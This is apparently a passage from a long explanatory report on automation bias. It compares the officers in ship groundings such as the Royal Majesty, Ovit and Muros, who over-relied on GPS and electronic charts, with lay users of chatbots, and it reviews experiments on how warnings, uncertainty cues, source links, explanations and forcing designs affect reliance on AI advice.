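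The other instrument was the echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the ship. The officers normally set its alarm to 3 metres at sea, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for use in port. If it had been set to 3 metres, the alarm might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

### Sightings that seemed to confirm the course

A series of buoys marks the shipping lanes to Boston. At about 6:45 pm on 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the first buoy, known as BA. The ship passed the object at about 7:20 pm. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing what it was, but he told the captain that they had passed the buoy. He didn't mention that he hadn't seen it, and the captain didn't ask.

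The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from BA. The match in timing was bad luck. The echo alone could not show which buoy it was, so the chief officer used the GPS position to identify it. The captain then took the reported buoy as evidence that the ship was on course, which was circular because the identification already relied on the GPS position.

The second officer took over at 8 pm and had several more chances to notice the error:

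| Time | What happened | Second officer's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 8:30 pm | A lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights | Acknowledged the reports but did nothing more |
| 8:42 pm | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship about 16 miles west of the lanes | Apparently none |
| By 9:45 pm | The next buoy, BB, had not appeared by eye or on radar | Told the captain that he had seen it |
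| Soon after 10:10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report but did nothing more |
| About 10:20 pm | The ship veered and heeled over | Switched to manual steering |

The ship ran aground at 10:25 pm. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and not normally visible from there. The NTSB excused the missed radio call because the fishermen did not sound urgent and were mostly speaking Portuguese, but it was much more critical of the officer's response to the lights and the missing buoy.

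The second officer explained that he had reported the BB buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". The captain had sensibly asked about the ship's surroundings, but the answer he got came from the GPS. The second officer had also set his radar to a 6-mile range. When the captain reached the bridge and switched on the other radar at a 12-mile range, he saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

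### Routes planned across sandbanks

Under rules that took effect in stages from 2012, larger ships on international voyages must carry an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS). It shows the ship's live position on a digital chart and can check a planned route for dangers. Officers set a "safety contour", a depth line that separates safe from potentially unsafe water, and the system should sound an alarm before the ship crosses it.

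The Royal Majesty's planned route was safe, but its navigation equipment showed the wrong position. In two later groundings, the equipment showed the ship's position correctly, but the planned route crossed a charted sandbank.

The first was the tanker Ovit, which ran onto the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013 with a cargo of vegetable oil. According to the *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), an inexperienced third officer had planned the route and nobody else had checked it. The ECDIS had a page that described the route as unsafe at the top and listed its hazards, including the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. When investigators later showed this page to the ship's officers, the officers pointed to the words "no alarms" near the bottom and took them to mean that the route was clear,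 but those words referred to the data coming into the system.

The alarms were no help either. The company's formula for the safety contour was:

safety contour = (draught + squat) × 1.5 = (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres

Draught is how deep the ship sits in the water, and squat is how much lower it sits when moving. With the correct setting, the system would have used the next deeper line on the chart, at 20 metres. But the setting was still the manufacturer's default of 30 metres, so crossing that line had become routine. The Ovit had crossed it safely less than two hours before the grounding. A separate option had almost certainly switched off the contour alarm, and a faulty configuration, which may have dated from the ship's construction, prevented any alarm from sounding.

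At 4:11 am, 23 minutes before the grounding, an alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard as the ship approached the bank. An unqualified and unsupervised operator cancelled it while busy with another vessel. After the ship stopped, the chief officer assumed the engines had failed and took 19 minutes to realise the ship was aground.

The cargo ship Muros ran onto Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, on 3 December 2016. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) describes a more competent planner. The captain asked the second officer to change the route as she began her midnight watch, less than three hours before the grounding. She moved several points on the chart and looked over the result. The new track seemed too close to shallow water near another shoal, Cross Sand, so she zoomed in and found it was more than a mile clear. The track looked about as close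 to the shallows at Haisborough Sand, and she assumed it would be clear there too.

She had checked one apparent danger, found it harmless, and then assumed a real one was harmless too. Her mistake was understandable, because the zoomed-out chart was misleading at Cross Sand. In a reconstruction, it showed the track crossing the 10-metre depth line there, while the more detailed chart put the line over two miles away.

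The automatic route check flagged Haisborough Sand, but the warning was one of more than 3,000 for the whole voyage. At five seconds each, reading them all would have taken over four hours, longer than the time left before the ship reached the bank. She closed the list, assuming most of the warnings were about the harbour approaches. She knew she could run the check on one leg of the route at a time, but preferred to check the chart by eye.

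Somebody had also disabled the audible alarm and locked other alarm settings behind a password that the officers reportedly didn't know. The crew considered the lack of alarms an advantage. No alarm sounded when the ship crossed the depth line half an hour before it grounded.

MAIB lists four similar groundings from 2008 to 2014, including the Ovit's. In four of the five cases, counting the Muros, the audible alarm was either not working or disabled. In the fifth, on the same sandbank as the Muros, the officers had not set the zone ahead of the ship that triggers the alarm. These cases show that the Muros crew was not unusual in disliking the alarms, but not how many ships sail safely with them off. One ferry company had allowed crews across its fleet to disable the sound after masters complained that constant alarms were distracting.

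### How officers use electronic charts

The repeated groundings prompted MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, to study why crews did not use the systems as the designers intended. For their *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), investigators interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018. The study was qualitative, so it explains officers' habits better than it measures how common they are. Some officers may also have been guarded with accident investigators.

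Most users were generally satisfied with their systems and especially valued seeing the ship's position in real time. The main benefit they reported was spending less time plotting positions by hand, according to Seatrade Maritime. The investigators wrote that officers "presumably" used the time saved for work such as keeping a lookout.

Alarms were the most common annoyance. *ECDIS Application and Usability*, the full study published by DMAIB, reports that some officers silenced or disabled them, while others routinely acknowledged them without finding out what had caused them. Both habits make some sense in a narrow channel with a pilot on board, where the ship is constantly close to charted dangers and everyone is watching the water. They are much riskier at night on the open coast, when one officer may be in charge and not looking at the screen. In a separate survey quoted in the study,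 45% of all respondents and 60% of third officers agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

Part of the problem is that officers often can't set a useful safety contour. If a ship needs 11 metres of water and the chart has depth lines only every 10 metres, the system uses the 20-metre line and treats a lot of safe water as dangerous.

Many users understood only the functions they needed every day. They could plot and load routes, but most had trouble explaining the safety settings, the alerts or the limits of the sensors. They were sceptical about alerts they didn't understand, but had unfounded confidence in the information on the screen. Few had trained for malfunctions, and some captains were reluctant to disconnect the GPS even for a drill.

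According to the study, officers relied on ECDIS because it was usually right. Checking the position by another method seldom revealed a discrepancy, so some officers considered it counterproductive. Only those who had experienced a wrong chart or a GPS failure without warning fully understood why the checks were needed. Fewer officers will have had that experience as the system becomes more reliable.

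The investigators found less support for the common complaint that officers stare at the screen instead of looking out of the window. In open water, officers seldom looked at the ECDIS because it showed little. Some said it gave them more time to look outside because they no longer had to keep walking to the chart table.

### Separating the causes

Fatigue probably played no part in the Royal Majesty's grounding. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before the watch when the ship grounded, and the NTSB ruled fatigue out. Fatigue is a more plausible factor on the Muros, which grounded at 2:48 am after more than two uneventful hours. MAIB thought the second officer's alertness was very low and that she might have dozed off at times. The bridge had an alarm to detect an inactive watchkeeper, but the lookout kept resetting it. If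 she did fall asleep, her failure to react to the shallow water is weak evidence of how much she trusted the ECDIS.

The officers of the Royal Majesty had learned the system on the job and were not tested on it, and the cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's courses. But training alone was not enough on the Ovit, where all the deck officers had completed both a general ECDIS course and one on their own model. The captain had been too embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers. On the Muros, the second officer knew how to use the system but still relied on a quick look at the chart.

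The *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin*, from Australia's maritime regulator AMSA, also points to training. ECDIS problems led to 23 of 502 ship detentions (5%), and all 23 involved officers who were unfamiliar with the system. However, a poorly designed system is harder to learn.

Complacency, in the sense of checking too rarely, describes the missing Loran-C comparison quite well. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, but a comparison would have taken little time, and the ship was heading for one of the most dangerous stretches of the American coast. The term fits the hourly plots poorly, because the officers made that check regularly. They didn't realise that it could not reveal this kind of error, and that more diligent plotting would only have added more wrong positions to the chart.

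### Does "complacency" blame the operator for the designer's fault?

The word "complacency" can make a design problem sound like a character flaw. When the captain of the Ovit was told that the ship had lost propulsion in the Dover Strait, he decided to stay in his cabin. After the Ovit grounding, MAIB described this decision as "an astounding level of complacency". Three years later, in the Muros report, MAIB acknowledged that its earlier investigations had focused on operators' ability to use ECDIS. Crews kept switching off automated functions, and MAIB now took this as a sign of wider problems with the system's design.

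The joint study also argues that criticising users for overreliance is unlikely to work if the design of the system causes it. Crews on ships from different companies had disabled the same alarms, which is hard to explain by the carelessness of a few individuals. The argument is strongest for the Muros warnings. An officer who has learned that nearly all of 3,000 warnings are irrelevant is acting sensibly by ignoring them, even if the ship then runs aground.

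But poor design does not explain some of the officers' failures. The Royal Majesty's second officer reported a buoy he had not seen. The Ovit's captain did not review the route, and its chief officer did not look out for the Varne Bank buoys, whose lights were visible 25 minutes before the grounding. Blaming the designer can also understate the shipping company's responsibility. Ovit's managers had written detailed ECDIS procedures, but an inspector who came aboard ten days before the grounding did not notice that the alarm was silent or that the officers could not use the system.

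The NTSB blamed the grounding on the officers' overreliance, the company's failure to train them, the design of the bridge equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. This seems fair, but the causes applied at different times. For most of the voyage, the officers had little to alert them except two small abbreviations and an instrument they seldom compared with the GPS. In the last two hours, however, the lookouts were reporting things that did not match the map.

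In laboratory studies, people monitored a reliable system poorly even when it was in the centre of the screen, which also counts against treating complacency as just a name for bad design. But designers can expect complacency, because it happened to ordinary, capable people. STN Atlas anticipated it in the manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot, which warned that the navigator might lose interest in supervising the autopilot if everything worked perfectly, and suggested that a later generation of equipment should do the supervising automatically.

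## Where does the comparison with aviation and shipping hold, and where does it fail?

The officers on the Royal Majesty and a householder asking a chatbot about a fuse box both rely on a machine that is usually right and whose wrong output looks just like its right output. Their situations differ in most other ways, and some of the differences favour the householder.

### What carries over

People check less when something has been reliable for a long time, whether or not a computer is involved. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A track crew had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed it would be safe to do so again.

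The evidence that chatbots have this effect is less direct. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that got half of them wrong. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. Regular users also tended to trust chatbots more. This may be because good service builds trust, or because people who already trust chatbots use them more.

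People also accept a plausible answer instead of searching for other evidence. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those with access to an AI's answers checked less and did worse than those without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

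People also take a chatbot's silence as a sign of safety, perhaps more readily than an instrument's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people in a conversation draw conclusions from what the other party leaves out. A knowledgeable friend explaining how to use bleach would mention the danger of mixing it with descaler, so a listener who hears no warning assumes there is no danger. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that two lapses can compound when a model focused on one task omits a danger it would otherwise report and the person who trusts it doesn't look for one. The second lapse is a prediction from older research on automation, and the paper did not observe it in chatbot users.

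The lack of a warning from a chatbot is also weaker evidence of safety than silence from a working alarm, because the alarm has measured something and the chatbot has only what the user typed to go on. It may give no warning because the user didn't mention the descaler.

### Training and instruments

| | Airliner or ship | Lay user with a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Required for the job | Usually none in the subject |
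| Other evidence | Separate instruments and the view outside | Whatever the user thinks to look up |
| Purpose of the machine | A defined function | Almost any question |
| The person's task | Mostly watching a process | Asking, then deciding whether to act |
| After a serious accident | An official investigation | Often no investigation |

Nearly all the pilots in the false-fire experiment shut down a healthy engine despite their training. Training may even contribute to the problem. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener wrote in a 1981 paper, quoted by Aerossurance, that experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency, which makes crews hurry through checklists and can lead them to take shortcuts. But the pilots in the experiment knew which other signs to look for, so they could have caught the error.

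A lay user may check advice carefully and still miss the error, as with the misleading explanations in the dermatology experiments. A little knowledge doesn't necessarily help either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

Officers on a ship's bridge also benefit because somebody has already decided which instruments matter and put them within reach. The Royal Majesty's Loran-C receiver was showing the right position all along, and the officers needed only to compare it with the GPS. A householder with a wiring question could consult a diagram, the manufacturer's instructions or an electrician, but has to work out which would settle it.

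### One voice for every subject

An autopilot holds a course and a GPS receiver gives a position, so their users can learn where they tend to fail, even if many never do. A chatbot will discuss tides, tax and chest pain in the same confident tone. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can create an illusion of universal competence. Okumura observes that the consistent tone is a particular problem for users who have no established way of checking advice on the subject.

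Users learn less about reliability from experience with a chatbot than from experience with a navigation instrument. A captain who has used a GPS receiver for three years has real evidence of how well it gives positions. Someone who has received 200 good recipes from a chatbot has learned very little about the quality of its advice on circuit breakers, but may trust that advice as much as the recipes.

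Users might compensate by reading answers on dangerous subjects more carefully, but nobody seems to have tested this properly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong AI answers and found none that varied the subject to see whether people became more careful. Studies of medical advice, for instance, used only medical questions.

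Chatbots can also have a friendly manner, unlike instruments such as altimeters. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but had the same factual content. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing it, although their accuracy was not significantly lower.

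### Asking instead of monitoring

Pilots and ships' officers spend much of their time watching for something to go wrong. A chatbot user usually has a question and wants to know what to do, so following wrong advice (a commission error) is a bigger part of the problem than for someone monitoring a process. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission.

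In some respects, checking AI advice is easier than monitoring automation on an aircraft or ship. The user doesn't have to stay alert for hours, because the advice arrives while they are paying attention, and it contains specific claims to check. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, explaining automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). The user can often wait before acting, too. A householder can leave a socket alone until the weekend, while a pilot with a fire warning has to decide quickly.

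But people don't necessarily use that time to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in a cooperative exchange seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. For example, someone trying to get a socket working is focused on that task and may not question the advice.

Omission errors also occur with chatbots, because a user who follows an otherwise sound plan may never discover what it left out. Research on alarms that fail to sound is therefore still relevant, even though chatbot users aren't monitoring instruments.

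### What happens after a failure

Aviation researchers can draw on decades of official investigations. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, reproduces an analysis of 14 US accidents. The analysis records who made the error in each accident and whether they failed to perceive something, misunderstood it or failed to foresee what would happen next. A similar analysis of 143 incident reports found that failure to monitor was the main problem, most often because other tasks had distracted the crew.

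The nearest equivalent for AI is much less informative. Ibrahim and colleagues used three LLMs to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Incidents involving overreliance increased in number as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady. These totals cover AI systems of every kind and don't show why people failed to catch the errors.

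Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Judges in several countries have also penalised lawyers who filed AI-generated documents with invented citations. These rulings may encourage organisations and professionals to check more carefully, but they do little for someone using a general-purpose chatbot alone.

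Developers have records of users' conversations with the AI, a resource that the Royal Majesty's investigators lacked. These records could show exactly what answer the user received and what the user asked next. But developers would have to learn that someone had come to harm before they could use the records this way.

### When is too little checking complacency?

A missed error doesn't prove that anybody was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency means checking less often than is optimal, so an observer has to know the optimal rate before calling an operator complacent. A night guard who passes each door once an hour will miss about five in six ten-minute break-ins, but is still doing the job well if more frequent rounds would leave more important work undone.

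Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In a British analysis of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of cases. Aerossurance suggests that this may have been a convenient label in some of them.

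*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to apply the stricter standard. The researchers worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigned a penalty to departures from it. In that simulation, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency explanation would suggest. But these people became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They may therefore have monitored poorly partly because they were still learning a difficult task.

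### What a check is worth

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answer. Ignoring competing tasks, a check is worthwhile when:

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

The detection rate is the share of errors that this check would catch. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser is wrong 2% of the time, acting on a wrong answer costs £10,000, and a quick check takes £20 worth of time and effort. Without a check, the expected loss is £200 per answer.

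| Check | Errors caught | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the check | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pilot compares another instrument | 95% | £190 | £20 | £170 |
| A lay user rereads the answer | 5% | £10 | £20 | −£10 |
| A lay user asks a professional | 90% | £180 | £50 | £130 |

On these numbers, a pilot who skips the check is complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense, but a lay user who doesn't reread the answer isn't, because rereading costs more than it saves. A check that costs £20 has to catch at least 10% of the errors to break even. A professional would easily catch that many, and asking one is worthwhile even at £50. A user who could ask a professional and doesn't may well be complacent, but someone who can't reach or afford one may have no useful check.

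Urging that person to be more vigilant will not help. In the paper that Aerossurance discusses, the human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones suggests that instead of speaking of "complacency", we ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. A lay user can also see the risk, be unwilling to accept it, and have no way to find out whether the answer is wrong. Vigilance could even backfire, because someone who believes that rereading catches half of all errors may feel reassured afterwards and decide not to call the electrician.

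The result depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss were £1 million, rereading would avoid an expected £1,000, well above its £20 cost, but it would still miss 95% of the errors. If the error rate fell to 0.2% and the loss stayed at £10,000, even the pilot's check would save only £19, less than it costs. Some decline in checking is therefore sensible as a machine improves, unless the possible loss is enormous, as it is with an airliner full of people.

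The formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting good advice. If rereading led the lay user to reject 2% of the right answers, at a cost of £500 each time, this would add an expected loss of about £10 and cancel the benefit.

Needless checking is also a mistake, and LLMs make it too. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test an unreliable partner. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 scenarios, but the models ran 108 tests in those scenarios, and 61 of these tests would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

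*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Its model schedules pauses for confirmation by balancing the time users spend confirming steps against the time they would lose redoing work if they found a mistake late. In a test with 48 people, the scheduled pauses shortened tasks by about 14% compared with confirming only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred the pauses. The schedule saves time if users recognise a mistake when they see one. That is realistic for a shopping cart with the wrong pizza ingredients, one of the tasks in the preliminary study, but much less so for a wiring plan.

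### Comparing sources and asking again

Lay users can check an answer better by searching the web, opening the links under it or asking another chatbot than by rereading it. If ten minutes of searching caught half the errors in the example, it would avoid £100 of expected loss, and few people would value ten minutes that highly. Checking a tide table or a medicine's leaflet might catch nearly all of them.

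People vary widely in how often they check AI answers against other sources. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 of the 199 participants opened at least one source other than AI for every question, and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which links to evidence reduced overreliance even though few people examined the evidence. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always supplied working links, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited.

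Checking also had limited benefits. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more pages were not significantly more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting to verify an answer from succeeding, and many of these participants seem to have tried and failed. Opening other AI sources predicted better accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the original chatbot was right, so a second AI opinion apparently helped people accept good answers more than it helped them reject bad ones.

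But the test was unusually hard. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants who searched were likely to find the same mistake, as the Royal Majesty's chart repeated the error in its GPS. Comparing sources should work better for questions with one authoritative answer. The researchers also did not assign participants to search more or less, so those who opened many pages may have been the ones who were struggling.

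Asking again takes even less effort. If the effort of sending a follow-up message is valued at £2, the message needs to expose only 1% of the errors in the example to be worthwhile. Okumura's request to reconsider restored the missing caution in most answers, so for some omissions a follow-up could expose far more than 1%. But that request named the right subject, which was causal relationships, and a user who doesn't know what is missing may not know what to ask about.

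### Do visible mistakes keep users wary?

Chatbots make some mistakes that anyone can see, while the Royal Majesty's GPS had given its officers very few reasons to doubt it in three and a half years. Those visible mistakes could help users stay alert. In the 1993 monitoring experiments, people whose automated monitor varied in reliability caught far more of its failures than people whose monitor was consistent, and chatbots' reliability varies a lot. Many users are already careful, as the 82 people who checked every question show.

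Experiments with students and pilots give some reason to doubt that people rely less on automation after it fails. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could choose whether to let an automated system sort letters from numbers. They used it no less after it had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. The students had not relied on it heavily to begin with, though, so their use may have had little room to fall.

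Wariness can also lead to mistakes. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to answer correctly when it was wrong, but less likely when it was right. Overall, this suspicion slightly reduced their accuracy, even though half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Suspicion that matched the chatbot's errors this poorly would probably reduce accuracy more if the chatbot were right 98% of the time.

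Any protection users get from seeing mistakes will also shrink as developers remove those mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Someone who saw chatbots invent book titles and fail at simple sums in 2023 may still double-check a dosage, while someone whose first chatbot is a current model may go months without noticing a mistake.

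## What makes errors easier to notice?

As developers remove obvious mistakes, users get fewer reminders to check the AI's answers unless the product provides them. Many chatbots provide only a line of small print saying that AI can make mistakes.

### General and specific warnings

A standard warning that an AI can make mistakes probably does very little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed cases with ChatGPT, and such a warning did not change how they took its advice.

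Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a fuller warning worked somewhat better. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was wrong about half the time on the logic questions. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context.

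On the logic questions, the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad, but it had no such effect on the jar task. It did not significantly raise final accuracy on either task. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message, as they do with frequent alarms.

A more specific warning can lower people's trust in a chatbot without making them more certain about when to rely on it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual disclaimer or a series of cards. Each card described one risk and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some sets focused on health risks, and some also explained why LLMs make such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

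People who saw the cards had an average trust score of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the disclaimer, a moderate difference (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 without the cards). Seeing the cards went with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among those who least enjoy analytical thinking.

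The experiment did not measure whether anyone noticed a wrong answer. Lower trust prevents harm when people become warier of bad answers, but if they become warier of all answers, they may also reject good ones. The cards did at least shift preferences sensibly. People became less inclined to favour a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, while their preference for chatbots as companions hardly changed.

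Warnings about where a particular system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which such warnings helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. However, they can't protect users against failures that nobody has found yet.

### Stated uncertainty

People are much less likely to rely on a chatbot's answer when it sounds unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment with trivia questions in which people could accept a model's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on answers beginning "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

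It is difficult to make a chatbot sound unsure about its wrong answers but not its correct ones. In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots rated their confidence as "high" for every emergency they missed. A chatbot that hedges too often can instead lead users to reject correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and that it hedges on half of those and on 10% of the correct ones. Users who reject all 108 hedged answers will avoid 10 errors but lose 98 correct answers. The other 10 errors will have no hedge, which may make them seem more trustworthy. If the chatbot hedged on only 1% of correct answers, users would lose about one correct answer for each error avoided.

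Bo and colleagues also tested a visual version that highlighted in pink and red the words to which the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlights followed bad advice less often, but they also tended to follow good advice less often. This is partly because the highlights show uncertainty about words rather than facts. A model may split its probability between "roughly" and "about" but give the number that follows a probability close to 100%.

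### Links to sources

A link lets users look for the evidence themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from an imaginary LLM. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What the reply contained | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
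| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links without an explanation helped most against wrong answers. But chatbots nearly always give an explanation, so the useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Adding links to an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points when the AI was wrong and did not lower it when the AI was right. People took an average of 13 seconds longer on right answers and 23 seconds longer on wrong ones, but they still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so this share would probably be lower for everyday questions.

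Of the 308 people given links, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the study were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on in practice. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. A bad link could do more harm than no link, since several participants said that just having links made an answer more credible.

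Some wrong explanations contained a contradiction that readers could spot from the text alone. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make Brazil's share about half. People answered correctly 30% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight such contradictions.

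### When explanations help

Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in the dermatology experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions under which explanations make this less likely. In their five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its route on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

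On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no measurable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of two ways of getting the right answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when:

effort of checking the explanation < effort of solving the task alone

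A small maze takes about as much effort to solve as to check, so drawing the AI's route on it saves little effort. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but tracing a drawn route across it is quick. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), checking was slow again, and people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so the reward for being right matters as well as the effort of checking.

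Explanations make errors easier to notice when checking the explanation takes much less effort than solving the problem. The maze explanations worked because everyone can recognise a wall. A householder who can't work out the right fuse also has much to gain from an explanation that is easy to check, but an explanation about a fuse may refer to cable sizes and current ratings. Someone who has never heard of these would have to learn a good deal of the subject to find the faulty step, which takes nearly as much effort as solving the problem.

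Developers could sometimes make errors easier to notice by having the chatbot describe something the user can observe. For example, a chatbot recommending a replacement fuse could say what the label on the old fuse should read if the advice is right, and tell the user to stop if it reads anything else. This would catch only mistakes that show up on the label.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

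An easy check helps only if people use it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. They come from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

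When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% for people working without AI. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed (57% with the forcing designs and 56% without), so people must have benefited less from good suggestions. These averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two.

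Later tests had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered before seeing the advice, but they still made many poor choices between their own answer and the model's. They got 46% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, and would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the model had it. In the dermatology experiments, the order effect among physicians was not statistically significant.

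Someone who has no idea what is causing a pain can't usefully write down a diagnosis before asking a chatbot, but they can decide whether they would normally call a doctor about it. If they would, and the chatbot then says there is no need, they will at least notice that the advice changed their plan.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

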